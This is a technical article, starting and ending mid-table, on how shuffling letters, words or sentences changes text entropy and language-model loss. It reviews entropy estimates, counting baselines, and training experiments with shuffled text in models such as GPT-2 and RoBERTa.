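| Words | 360 | 8.5 |
| Letters within each word | 15,552 | 13.9 |
| All 17 letters pooled, spaces removed | about 1.24 × 10¹¹ | 36.8 |

The inner-letter shuffle changes nothing, because no word in the sentence has more than one inner letter. A longer word like "shuffle" has five inner letters, two of them the same, which gives 60 arrangements, or 5.9 bits.

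For letters within each word, the five three-letter words have 6 arrangements each and "on" has 2, so the total is $6^5 \times 2 = 15{,}552$. For the pooled letters, the sentence has five t's, three a's, two h's and two e's, and five letters that occur once:

$$\frac{17!}{5!\,3!\,2!\,2!} \approx 1.24\times10^{11}$$

If the five spaces are shuffled along with the letters, the figure rises to 51.5 bits. If the spaces are removed, they should also be removed from the unshuffled copy.

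Scrambling the letters within words adds more random bits than shuffling the words (13.9 versus 8.5), but it probably destroys less information, because most readers can still work out the words and their order. A strong model might therefore have a high loss on scrambled letters but still answer questions about the text correctly.

Pooling all the letters removes much more information. "A hot cat met the ants" uses the same 17 letters as "the cat sat on the mat", so the pooled letters aren't enough to tell which words were in the sentence.

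### Two causes of a higher loss

A model's loss on shuffled text can be high because the text is harder for any predictor, or because the model adapts badly. The rise in loss between the original and the shuffled copy combines the two:

$$\text{rise in loss} = \underbrace{H(Y)-H(X)}_{\text{harder text}} + \underbrace{\text{excess on } Y - \text{excess on } X}_{\text{poorer fit}}$$

A model trained on ordinary English assigns high probability to a noun or an adjective soon after "the". In shuffled text, the next word could be any of the words left in the sentence. If the model still assigns too much probability to nouns, its loss is higher than necessary.

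The rise in loss is sometimes large enough to prove that the model's fit got worse. Since $H(X \mid B)$ can't be negative, the floor can't rise by more than the average ordering cost, and any rise in loss beyond that must be extra excess loss. Take a test set of 20-word sentences with no repeated words, where the ordering cost is $\log_2(20!)$, or about 61 bits. Suppose a model averages 100 bits per sentence on the originals and 190 on the shuffled copies (again, invented numbers). Its loss has risen by 90 bits, and at least about 29 of those are extra excess loss.

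If the shuffled loss is 150 bits instead, the rise is only 50 bits and this test is inconclusive, because harder text could account for the whole rise. The ordering cost of 61 bits is the floor, so a shuffled loss below it would point to a faulty shuffle.

A model might also need to process some of the text before it can detect the shuffling. This should add little loss if the model has a good way of predicting shuffled text. Suppose it initially assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the document being shuffled, and averages its possible predictions, weighted by their probabilities given the text so far. Its total loss is then at most $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 20 bits, higher than if it had used only its predictions for shuffled text from the start. Over 1,000 words, that is 0.02 bits per word. A large gap that persists through a long document needs another explanation, such as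 the model never having learned a good way to predict shuffled text.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, show that a model can fail to adapt even when it has learned almost everything it could from its training data. They trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on artificial sequences in which each of the 64 possible tokens stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. Because they designed the source, they could calculate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian predictor, which knows the general kind of source but has to infer the details of each sequence as it goes.

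The transformers were then tested on sequences with the 64 labels randomly permuted, which hid the pairs from a predictor that still used the original labeling. In one setting, after 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor for the training data lost 2.299 bits per token more than a predictor given the exact new source, and the transformer lost 2.309 more. Nearly all of the transformer's extra loss therefore came from fitting the training data rather than from learning it poorly.

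This permutation changed labels rather than positions, and the sequences weren't language, but the same distinction should apply to shuffled text. A language model's excess loss on shuffled text might arise because the training set contained little of it or because the network learned badly from its training data. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor for web-scale training data, so a loss test can't currently separate these explanations.

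### Baselines that separate them

The most useful baseline is a unigram model, meaning one that predicts from word frequencies alone, that updates its frequencies as it reads. After $t$ words, of which $c_t(w)$ were the word $w$, it predicts

$$p(w) = \frac{c_t(w) + \alpha\,q(w)}{t+\alpha}$$

Here $q(w)$ is the word's frequency in ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets how many words of evidence that frequency counts as. Suppose "whale" makes up one word in 100,000 of ordinary text and $\alpha$ is 100. At the start of a document, "whale" takes 16.6 bits to encode. If it turns up four times in the first 200 words, the next one takes 6.2 bits.

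The reference frequencies matter because a model that used only raw counts would give zero probability to any word it hadn't seen yet, making its loss infinite the first time a new word appeared. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with four possible symbols, raw counts still gave an infinite expected loss in 75% of its cases after 16 symbols had been seen.

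A standard fix is to add a small constant to every count. Schürmann and Grassberger, in *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, discuss Laplace's rule, which adds one, and Chlon and colleagues use a version that adds a half. Both work well with a few symbols and badly with a large vocabulary. With 50,000 words, adding a half to each count is like starting with 25,000 imaginary observations. In the whale example, the fifth "whale" would still take 12.5 bits.

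The updating unigram model has the same total loss on a document whatever the word order. In each predicted probability, the denominator depends only on the position, and the numerator depends only on how often the word has already occurred. One run therefore gives the loss on both the original and the shuffled copy.

A language model that does worse than this simple counting baseline on shuffled text has adapted badly, and its excess loss is at least the difference between the two losses. A model that does better may still be some way above the floor, because a perfect predictor of shuffled text would also use connections between words that the baseline doesn't use. For example, a document containing "goalkeeper" is likely to contain "penalty". The comparison suits shuffled documents better than isolated sentences, where few words repeat and the baseline learns almost nothing. If the words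 are shuffled within sentences, the counts can carry over from one sentence to the next.

A model trained on text shuffled in the same way can give a lower estimate of the floor, because it can learn which words go together. Its loss on new shuffled text is still at or above the floor on average, so the lowest loss that any such model reaches is the best available upper limit on the floor. The number of bits needed to specify the shuffled order gives a lower limit. The entropy of the original text gives another, but it isn't known exactly. As *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes, a model's loss on real text gives only an upper limit on the text's entropy.

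The change in loss through the document is also informative. Even a perfect predictor's loss falls as a shuffled document goes on, because each word reveals more about the bag. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has detected the shuffle. A loss that falls faster than the baseline's would be better evidence.

Another test measures how much of a model's loss comes from its sensitivity to word order that carries no information. In a uniformly shuffled document, the order of the words so far is irrelevant to what comes next. The tester can therefore reshuffle those words several times and average the probabilities the model gives to the true next word. Chlon and colleagues prove that, when order is irrelevant, the model's excess loss equals the excess loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative amount due to the model's sensitivity to order. If the document was shuffled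 within sentences, the tester must also reshuffle within sentences.

Their measurements suggest that ordinary language models can adapt to sources without order, at least in very simple cases. They gave two older Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, sequences of 256 random digits and compared the models' predictions with ideal predictions, after a small adjustment to rule out probabilities near zero. With two possible digits, the excess over the ideal was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022. Shuffled English is a much harder test because it has tens of thousands of possible words, most of them rare.

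### Structure kept and removed

The bit counts measure how much randomness a shuffle adds, but not which kinds of structure it removes. The kinds removed depend on the shuffle unit and the shuffle scope. A shuffle keeps structure inside the unit, because the unit moves as a whole, and structure larger than the scope, because no unit leaves its scope. It removes the structure in between, except what survives by chance.

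In the table, "topic" means which subject words appear together in a document, and "discourse order" means the order of events or arguments from one sentence to the next. "Decodable" means a reader can usually recover the structure by unscrambling the words first.

| Shuffle | Letter frequencies | Spelling | Vocabulary | Local word order | Syntax | Topic | Discourse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
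| Inner letters | kept | partly kept | decodable | kept | decodable | decodable | kept |
| Letters within words | kept | lost | decodable | kept | decodable | decodable | kept |
| Letters across text | kept | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Words within sentences | kept | kept | kept | lost | lost | kept | kept |
| Words across a document | kept | kept | kept | lost | lost | kept | lost |
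| Words across a corpus | kept | kept | kept | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Blocks of words within sentences | kept | kept | kept | partly kept | partly kept | kept | kept |
| Sentences across a document | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | lost |

In *Dynamic entropies, long-range correlations, and fluctuations in complex linear structures* (1995), Ebeling, Neiman and Pöschel shuffled *Moby-Dick* by letters, words, sentences, pages and chapters, and stated the part of this rule that concerns units. Each shuffle kept the letter frequencies and the patterns smaller than the unit, and removed the larger patterns. The scope of every shuffle was the whole book, so there was no larger structure to preserve.

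Calling syntax "lost" is a simplification, because shuffled words keep their endings. This matters even in English, which relies heavily on word order to show who did what. In any order, the words "dogs", "chases" and "cat" suggest that the cat is doing the chasing, since "chases" needs a singular subject. Languages with more inflection keep more of this information. A Latin noun's ending often shows whether it is the subject or the object, so a word shuffle can do less damage to a Latin sentence than to an English one.

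What a block shuffle keeps depends heavily on where the cuts fall. When O'Connor and Andreas shuffled two news sentences together in three-word blocks, "join the board" and "Mr. Vinken is" survived intact, but the cuts separated "will" from "join". If the cuts fall at random places, two different ways of cutting and reordering can produce the same text, so counting the possible reorderings overstates the number of bits removed.

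A reader could still learn most of the facts from an encyclopedia article with its sentences shuffled, though a shuffled detective story might reveal the murderer in the first line. *Long-range fractal correlations in literary corpora* describes sentence-shuffled text as "grammatically correct, though hardly meaningful", which is too strong for some kinds of writing. Specifying the order of 20 different sentences takes 61 bits, the same as for 20 different words, but in a 400-word document that is only 0.15 bits per word. An average loss per word could easily hide the effect of a sentence shuffle, so a test of discourse order should use total loss or a task that depends on the order of events.

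## How much structure is left: text measurements and training experiments

Some researchers have compared the statistics of real and shuffled texts to measure how much real text contains of each kind of structure in the table above. Others have trained models on shuffled text and tested what they learned. Both kinds of evidence suggest that shuffling words within sentences leaves a lot of information behind, because word order is largely predictable from the words themselves. Shuffling over longer stretches removes much more.

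### About 3.5 bits per word

Montemurro and Zanette compared the entropy of 7,077 texts in eight languages with the entropy of the same texts after shuffling the words across each whole text. They calculated the shuffled entropy by dividing the information needed to specify the word order, described in the previous section, by the number of words.

The entropy per word of the original text is much harder to estimate. Montemurro and Zanette estimated it from how often the text repeats itself. At each point in a text, a program finds the shortest run of words that hasn't occurred earlier. More predictable text repeats itself more, so these runs are longer. In the simplest version, the estimated entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of words searched, divided by the average length of the runs. For example, if the search covers 65,536 words and the runs average three words, the estimate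 is 16/3, or about 5.3 bits per word.

They also applied the method to translations of the Bible into 75 languages. Some of the results, in bits per word:

| Texts | Shuffled | Original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Egyptian | 6.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Finnish | 10.4 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Bibles, 25 Indo-European languages | 9.65 | 6.05 | 3.60 |
| Bibles, 2 creole languages | 7.75 | 4.88 | 2.88 |
| Bible, 1 Altaic language | 10.85 | 6.52 | 4.33 |

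The difference averages 3.56 bits across the Bibles, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The entropies themselves vary more than twice as much. Montemurro and Zanette call the difference a universal feature of language, which seems a little strong because it ranges from 2.9 to 4.3 bits across language families. It is still surprisingly stable, given how much grammar and vocabulary differ.

A difference of 3.5 bits means that a perfect predictor of the original text has about 11 times lower perplexity per word than a predictor that uses only word frequencies. Shuffling all the words in a long text raises the irreducible loss by roughly the same amount. The maximum increase is smaller when words are shuffled only within sentences. Specifying the order of 20 words takes at most 61 bits, so shuffling a 20-word sentence can raise the loss by at most 3.05 bits per word.

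The difference of 3.5 bits per word is a sign that word order is predictable, not that it carries 3.5 bits of meaning per word. The difference is large because real texts use only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. If people used every order of the same words equally often, the difference would be zero, even though readers could still learn a great deal from the order.

### How far to trust an entropy estimate

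Entropy estimates converge slowly because the structure of a text extends over long distances and no text is long enough to show all of it. Schürmann and Grassberger illustrate this with about 70 million characters of English, reduced to 26 letters and the space. They counted blocks of characters and calculated how uncertain the next character is, given the ones before it. The estimate is 4.08 bits with no preceding characters, 2.26 with three, 1.95 with four and 1.78 with five. It is still falling when the sample becomes too small for the method, since there are 387 million possible six-character blocks, over five times the number of characters in the sample. Five characters are also only about one word of context, far too little to capture grammar.

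Entropy estimates based on short contexts are too high because they miss longer patterns, while estimates from small samples are too low because many possible blocks never appear and the ones that do seem more predictable than they are. To a first approximation, an estimate from $N$ observations of $M$ possible blocks is too low by $(M-1)/2N$ nats. Correcting for this works only if most blocks occur many times.

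Methods based on repeated runs handle long patterns better, and Montemurro and Zanette cite evidence that these methods converge even on fairly short texts. The absolute figures are still uncertain. Schürmann and Grassberger extrapolate to about 1.5 bits per letter for English, which is roughly 8 bits per word if a word and its space average 5.5 characters. Montemurro and Zanette's figures for English imply about 5.5 bits per word. Part of the gap probably arises because a letter-by-letter method has to account for the spelling of every new word, and the two studies also used different texts. But a gap of nearly 3 bits is large compared with a difference of 3.5 bits. The comparison between languages is more reliable than the absolute figures because it uses one method throughout.

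### Patterns that extend over pages

The 3.5 bits include more than grammar. A word shuffle across a whole book also scatters the words that belong to a particular scene or topic. Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti (2012), in *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts*, measured these longer patterns in ten novels. They marked each occurrence of a letter with a 1 and every other character with a 0, then counted the 1s in windows of $t$ characters. The variance of that count grows with the window:

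$$\sigma^2(t) \propto t^{\gamma}$$

If letters far apart are uncorrelated, γ is 1, and a window ten times as long has ten times the variance. If γ is 1.4, it has 25 times the variance, because passages rich in a letter tend to be near other passages rich in the same letter.

Altmann and colleagues then altered the novels in two ways. One version kept every space in place and moved each word to a random gap of the same length. "The cat sat on the mat" could become "mat the cat on sat the", where "on" stays in place because it is the only two-letter word. The other version recoded the text without shuffling it. Each distinct word was replaced everywhere with a random string of letters of the same length, so every "the" might become "qzk", which made the text unreadable.

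| Version | γ, *War and Peace* | γ, all ten novels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 ± 0.09 | 1.26 ± 0.11 |
| Words moved | 1.10 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.08 |
| Words recoded | 1.33 ± 0.08 | 1.20 ± 0.09 |

Moving the words destroyed most of the long-range correlation, while recoding them preserved most of it, so the correlation comes from where words recur in a book, not from their spelling. It is clearest for words tied to a topic. In *War and Peace*, γ is 1.39 for the letter "e" but 1.68 for the word "prince", which appears in bursts when a prince is in the scene.

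Montemurro and Zanette used a shuffle to find the scale of this clustering. They cut a book into equal parts and calculated, for each word, the entropy of which part an occurrence comes from. If a word occurs eight times in a book of eight parts, this entropy is 3 bits when every part has one occurrence and 0 when a single part has all eight. Even shuffled words cluster a little by chance, so they subtracted the real entropy from the average for shuffled copies:

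$$\Delta I = \sum_w p(w)\left[\langle \hat H(J\mid w)\rangle - H(J\mid w)\right]$$

In this formula, $p(w)$ is the word's frequency, $J$ is the part of the book, and the term in angle brackets is the average over shuffles. For Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind*, the result was largest when the parts were about 750 words long.

Shuffling words within sentences should leave nearly all of this intact, since no word moves more than a few dozen places. To remove topical patterns, a shuffle must span at least several pages, and probably the whole corpus.

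### Guessing the order from the words

If word order is predictable, it should be possible to recover it from the bag of words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the smallest version of GPT-2. The model scored every possible order of the last few tokens in 50-token passages. Seven tokens have 5,040 possible orders, and the model gave the true one the highest probability 83% of the time.

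They also measured how well the model predicted the next token without knowing the order of the tokens just before it. With all the tokens in order, its perplexity was 30.1.

| Tokens in unknown order | True order ranked first | Perplexity, likely orders count more | Perplexity, all orders count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.5% | 30.5 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 94.0% | 32.2 | 97.0 |
| 7 | 83.0% | 35.1 | 177.1 |

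The two perplexity columns come from the same model and the same words. When Whitammer and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over the possible orders and gave likely orders more weight, not knowing the order of seven tokens raised its loss by only 0.22 bits per prediction. When they gave all orders equal weight, the increase was 2.56 bits. The unordered words therefore still contained nearly all the information, but the model could use it only after the words were put back in a sensible order.

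The passages came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's own training data, so the model may have seen some of them, which would make the true order easier to pick out. Each bag also followed at least 43 tokens of ordinary text, which makes this much easier.

Whole sentences are harder to restore because twenty words have far too many orders to score one by one. Whitammer and colleagues therefore used a search that cuts a sentence in several places, rearranges the pieces, and keeps the change if GPT-2 assigns the result a higher probability. On the BLEU scale, which runs from 0 to 100, overlap with the original was 77 for Wikipedia sentences of five to nine words and 31 for those of 40 to 49 words. For the longest sentences, the search usually stopped at an order with a lower probability than the original, so a better search would have recovered more. With abstracts of scientific papers, the problem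 was instead that GPT-2 often assigned a higher probability to a wrong order than to the right one.

Three people compared 250 of the reconstructed Wikipedia sentences with the originals. Forty-seven were identical. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, the raters judged more than half of the pairs to be similar or identical in meaning. In one failure, the original described an essay by Mao Zedong that developed a thesis of Marx and Lenin, but in the reconstruction Marx and Lenin wrote the essay and the thesis was Mao's. The reconstructed sentence is grammatical and consistent with the bag of words.

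Larger versions of GPT-2 generally did better on a separate set of news sentences, so these 2021 figures understate what a current model could recover. But training helps only modestly. The best exact-restoration rate in *Language Re-generation*, about 23%, is close to Whitammer and colleagues' 19% (47 of 250), although the texts and models differed.

Whitammer and colleagues also tested whether the recovered order was good enough to be useful. They scored BERT models, trained on ordinary text for GLUE, a collection of older language-understanding tests, on three versions of the test sentences. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 83.7% with the original order, 65.5% with random order and 79.4% after GPT-2's reordering. On film reviews it was 91.9%, 80.7% and 86.0%. The main exception was CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence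 is grammatical. Its score, a correlation with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers, fell from 58.2 to 0.4 with random order and rose to only 39.2 after reordering. Many CoLA sentences are ungrammatical on purpose, so putting the words in their most natural order removes the errors the model is supposed to detect.

### Words with the same letters

Shuffling characters can make words with the same letters indistinguishable. Sperduti and Moreo count only 1.27% of the distinct words in the British National Corpus as affected, even when every letter can move (see the section on building test sets).

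Context settles most of these cases but not all. BERT chose correctly between "form" and "from" 99.7% of the time, but its accuracy was 39% for "spectre" when the alternative was "sceptre", and 31% for "premiss" when the alternative was "impress". The average of nearly 97% mostly reflects common words, so a test set with many unusual words could have more ambiguity that context doesn't resolve.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained small BERT models from scratch on three versions of Wikipedia: the normal text, a version with the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order ("embedding" became "ebddeimng"), and a version with all the letters alphabetised in words of four or more letters. After 500,000 training steps, the models' average GLUE scores were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694, respectively. With four times as much training, the inner-letter model's score rose to 0.709, while the all-letter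 model's stayed at 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting the inner letters only hides information, which more training can recover, but that sorting all the letters destroys some.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The normal model got no extra training, so the near-tie is between a model trained for 2 million steps and one trained for 500,000. The differences are also small, and every model scored close to chance on one of the eight tasks.

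The experiment is also weaker evidence about scrambled test sets than it seems, because alphabetical sorting gives the same result every time. "People" always becomes "pelope", and the model can learn that string like an ordinary word. Altmann and colleagues did something similar when they recoded words consistently. A random scramble can turn "people" into "poeple" in one sentence and "plopee" in the next, and a model trained on sorted letters has not been trained on that variation.

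### Models trained on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on word order. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. For some versions, they shuffled the words within each sentence before tokenisation. They then trained every version a little further on each test task, using sentences in normal order, and measured accuracy.

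The results depend heavily on the shuffle scope. In the table, QNLI is the task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. PAWS, described earlier, has pairs of sentences with nearly the same words.

| Text in the first stage of training | QNLI | PAWS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.5% | 94.5% | 86.1% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 89.1% | 89.7% | 82.6% |
| Words shuffled within stretches of 512 tokens | 85.0% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
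| Words drawn at random by frequency | 66.9% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| None | 62.2% | 56.6% | 65.7% |

Shuffling within sentences lowered the average score on the tasks measured by accuracy by only 3.3 points, and shuffling blocks of four words lowered it by 1.3. Drawing words at random from the whole corpus lowered it by 18 points and left the model little better on QNLI and PAWS than one that had skipped this stage of training. The 512-token shuffle fell in between, although its PAWS result varied a lot between runs. So the models mainly needed to see which words appear together in a sentence. This fits the text measurements, where much of the structure was also in how words cluster.

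A model whose scores on these tasks drop only slightly can still be much worse at grammar. Sinha and colleagues also had the models choose between a singular and a plural verb, without any further training, in sentences where at least one other noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". On a set balanced so that guessing would score 50%, the normal model scored 91%, the model trained on shuffled sentences scored 59%, and the one trained on blocks of four words scored 67%. The shuffled models did well on the other tasks partly because they learned about word order during the final training on normal sentences, and partly because those tasks don't depend much on word order.

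The perplexity results need careful reading. RoBERTa doesn't predict text from left to right. It fills in a hidden word using all the words on both sides, so Sinha and colleagues hid each word of a sentence in turn and averaged the results:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w\in S}\log p(w \mid S \text{ without } w)$$

The exponential of the negative average log-probability gives a "pseudo-perplexity", where lower is better. On normal text, the model trained on normal text had the lowest value, and the models trained on shuffled text had much higher values. The models trained on shuffled blocks of two, three and four words each did best on text shuffled in the same way, but the model trained on fully shuffled words did not. So models can learn the particular kind of shuffling they were trained on, at least when some local order remains.

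These pseudo-perplexity values don't include the added loss from random word order that the previous section calculated. The model is given every word but one and only has to predict the missing one, and the position of the gap in a uniformly shuffled sentence is irrelevant to that prediction. Pseudo-perplexity on shuffled text therefore can't be compared with the floor for a model that reads from left to right.

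### Fixed shuffles and random shuffles

Kallini and colleagues tested a claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn real languages only as easily as they learn languages no human could learn. They trained small GPT-2 models, which read left to right, from scratch on about 100 million words of English altered in different ways. They then measured each model's perplexity on new text altered in the same way as its training text.

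Some of the models were trained on deterministic shuffles, which are reversible and give all sentences with the same number of tokens the same new order. If the order for six-token sentences is 2, 1, 4, 6, 3, 5 and each word is one token, "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "cat the on mat sat the", and "a dog lay by my bed" becomes "dog a by bed lay my".

Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by three deterministic shuffles, and then by deterministic shuffles within windows of ten, five and three tokens. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout training, but the shuffle within windows of three and a rule that puts every other token first both came close.

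Kallini and colleagues infer that GPT-2 learns deterministic shuffles more easily than random ones. Perplexity alone doesn't establish this, because random shuffling raises the lowest perplexity any model could achieve. Deterministic shuffling leaves that minimum unchanged, so the whole gap between deterministically shuffled and ordinary English is excess loss, which shows that the models didn't fully learn the shuffling rule.

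Each model trained on a deterministic shuffle learned part of the shuffling rule, as shown by its lower perplexity on its own shuffle than on the others. *Anything Goes?* suggests that the rest was difficult to learn because the rule depends on the length of the sentence, which a model reading from left to right can't determine in advance.

*Anything Goes?* repeated the experiment in 12 languages, using about 10 million words of translated text so that the content was the same in each. Full shuffles remained clearly harder than the real language in every case, but the gap was smaller for mild local shuffles. In Italian, swapping every two neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than real Italian, though the difference could be chance. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the advantage of the real language over some shuffled versions shrank as training went on, and in some comparisons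 it was no longer statistically significant.

The same study found that perplexity can't in general separate real languages from shuffled ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three. The perplexity of a shuffled text is therefore hard to interpret without the perplexity of the same text unshuffled.

### Local predictability

All the models in these experiments found a shuffle harder when it moved words further from their neighbours. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, proposed a measure that might explain this. The *m*-local entropy of a language is the uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that sees only the previous $m-1$ symbols:

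$$H_m = \sum_{c} P(c)\,H(\text{next symbol} \mid \text{previous } m-1 \text{ symbols} = c)$$

Here $c$ runs over every string of $m-1$ symbols. A reversible shuffle that preserves length can't change the total entropy, but it can change this quantity a great deal.

Take an artificial language whose "sentences" are four coin flips in which the second repeats the first and the fourth repeats the third, such as HHTT. Each sentence contains 2 bits. Now put the odd-numbered flips first, so that HHTT becomes HTHT. Each sentence still contains 2 bits. In the original, a flip matches the one before it five times out of six on average, and the 2-local entropy is 0.65 bits. After the reordering, a flip has nothing to do with the one before it, and the 2-local entropy is 1 bit. The choice of $m$ matters, however. A predictor that sees two previous flips does better on the reordered version, because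 each flip then simply repeats the one two places back. (These figures leave out the start and end of each sentence.)

Someya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, on English altered by reversible shuffles like those of Kallini and colleagues. Both kinds of network did worse as *m*-local entropy rose, although the total entropy was the same. Because English is only one language and each shuffle also changes other things, they repeated the test with artificial languages generated by random machines that move between a few states and emit symbols with known probabilities. For these languages, they could calculate the entropies exactly and measure the models' excess loss directly, and this loss also rose with local entropy.

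For English, *m*-local entropy had to be estimated by counting short sequences, which has the problems that Schürmann and Grassberger describe. The artificial languages avoid these problems, so they provide stronger evidence. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that these networks learn nearby patterns more easily than distant ones. That would explain why shuffling within small windows does so little harm, and why a fixed rule that scatters words across a sentence is hard to learn even though it destroys no information.

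### A continuous scale of disorder

Window sizes offer only a few steps between normal and fully shuffled text. The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957, provides a continuous scale. It makes an order less likely the further it is from the original:

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\sigma)}}{Z}$$

In its most common form, $d(\sigma)$ is the number of pairs of words that have switched order, whether or not they are neighbours. For example, "cat the sat on mat the" is at distance 2 from "the cat sat on the mat". The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and θ sets how heavily the text is shuffled. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely, which is a uniform shuffle. As θ grows, the text approaches its original order.

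An easy way to sample from it is to go through the sentence and place the words one at a time. A new word normally goes at the end of those already placed, but it can go before some of them, and each word it passes multiplies the probability by $e^{-\theta}$.

With six different words and $e^{-\theta} = 0.5$, an average of 3.4 of the 15 word pairs switch order, compared with 7.5 in a uniform shuffle. The sentence stays unchanged about 5% of the time. Specifying the new order takes 7.6 bits if the original is known, against 9.5 for a uniform shuffle. The number of bits is only a lower limit on the irreducible loss at each setting, because a predictor that isn't given the original also has to infer it.

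A Mallows shuffle has no window edges, and any two words can trade places, although distant ones rarely do. It is therefore well suited to testing whether performance falls gradually with disorder or collapses at some point. Since the shuffle is random, a rise in loss as disorder increases still reflects both text that is harder to predict and a model that fits it less well. Reversible shuffles are better for isolating the effect of local predictability.

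### What practice with shuffled text adds

Training a model on shuffled text shows what a network can learn from it, which may be quite different from how an ordinary model processes such text without having trained on it. To measure this difference, Sinha and colleagues took the RoBERTa model pretrained only on normal text, fine-tuned it on either normal or shuffled task sentences, and tested it on 100 random orders of each test item.

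| Final training | Test sentences | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Normal | Shuffled | 68.1% | 62.2% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 80.0% | 65.2% |

On MNLI, shuffling the test sentences lowered the model's score by 18 points, and training on shuffled sentences recovered 12 of them. Most of the drop therefore came from unfamiliarity with shuffled text, and the shuffled words still held enough information to answer many of the questions the model had got wrong. On PAWS, shuffling lowered the score by 32 points and training recovered only 3, as expected for a task that depends on word order.

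## How trained language models score shuffled text

Most language models are not deliberately trained on shuffled text. When such a model processes shuffled text, its loss rises sharply and its internal states change, but neither change reliably indicates that the text is out of distribution.

### Shuffled code as a check for leaks

Sim used shuffled code to look for a bug. The layer that Sim added to GPT-2 keeps learning during the test. The program cuts the code into chunks of 512 tokens and measures how well the layer reconstructs some of the model's internal values for each chunk. If the reconstruction error is high, as it is for about half the chunks, the program adjusts the layer's weights by one step, runs the chunk again, and takes the loss from this second run.

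The second run could leak information. By then the layer has processed the whole chunk, so a programming mistake could let later tokens influence the predictions of earlier ones. This would lower the loss and look like successful learning.

Sim's check was to put the tokens of each sequence in random order and repeat the test with the smallest GPT-2.

| Input | Loss without updates | Loss with updates | Reduction |
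|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Python | 2.324 | 1.977 | 14.9% |
| Shuffled Python | 6.382 | 6.329 | 0.8% |

In shuffled code, the order of the earlier tokens doesn't help predict the next one, so a method that learns from order can gain almost nothing. A leaked token would help just as much as in normal code. Since the gain nearly vanished on shuffled code, Sim concludes that the improvement on normal code comes from real sequential patterns.

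This is good evidence against a crude leak that passes on the next token in any text, but weaker evidence against a leak that the layer could exploit only in normal code, which it was trained on. A second check partly addresses the second kind of leak. The update at each position normally uses that position and all earlier ones, and leaving out the position itself changed the loss only from 1.977 to 1.978. Both checks are single runs.

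The remaining 0.8% gain is plausible, because some names and symbols occur far more often in one file than in another, and a layer that adjusted to this would have a lower loss even on shuffled code. If anything, the gain is surprisingly small, since counting tokens would be enough to exploit that repetition.

The rise in loss from 2.324 to 6.382 nats per token takes perplexity from about 10 to 590, but it doesn't measure how badly the model adapted, because shuffled text is also harder to predict. Specifying a random order for 1,024 different tokens, the length of Sim's sequences, takes 5.94 nats per token, so this added difficulty could in principle account for the whole rise of 4.06. Real code repeats many tokens, so specifying its order takes fewer nats, but Sim doesn't calculate how many.

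The same model had a loss of 6.13 on the programming language Go, almost as high as on shuffled Python, but the updates cut it by 35%, to 4.01. Much of the loss on Go came from unfamiliar patterns that the layer could learn during the test. A model can therefore have nearly the same loss on two texts but reduce it by very different amounts when it adapts.

### Shuffling only the earlier context

Some older experiments shuffled only the first part of a text and measured the loss on the intact part that followed. This design keeps the scored tokens in their normal order, so the randomness of the shuffle doesn't add directly to their loss.

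In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested an LSTM on news and Wikipedia text, shuffling 20-token stretches of the context at different distances from the word to be predicted. Shuffling raised the loss a great deal within the last 20 tokens and far less before that. When they shuffled everything more than 50 tokens back, the loss hardly changed. Replacing those distant words with random text from the training set raised the loss, so the model was still using the words but not their order.

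*Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) found a similar result with a transformer. The researchers shuffled the first 256 tokens of a 512-token passage and scored the rest. The loss barely changed for tokens more than 50 places past the shuffled part.

As Khandelwal and colleagues point out, this kind of test exaggerates the importance of order, because a model that had trained on shuffled contexts would probably lose less. O'Connor and Andreas dealt with the problem by training a new model for each kind of shuffle. Each model received 512 altered tokens followed by up to 512 normal ones. They then calculated how much of the benefit of the extra context the alteration had removed:

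$$\text{share removed} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Each $L$ is the loss on the normal tokens, and $L_{\text{none}}$ comes from a model that never gets the extra context. A share of 0 means the alteration did no harm, and a share of 1 means it was as bad as deleting the context.

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Share removed, next 256 tokens | Share removed, following 256 tokens |
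|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled throughout | 31% | 50% |
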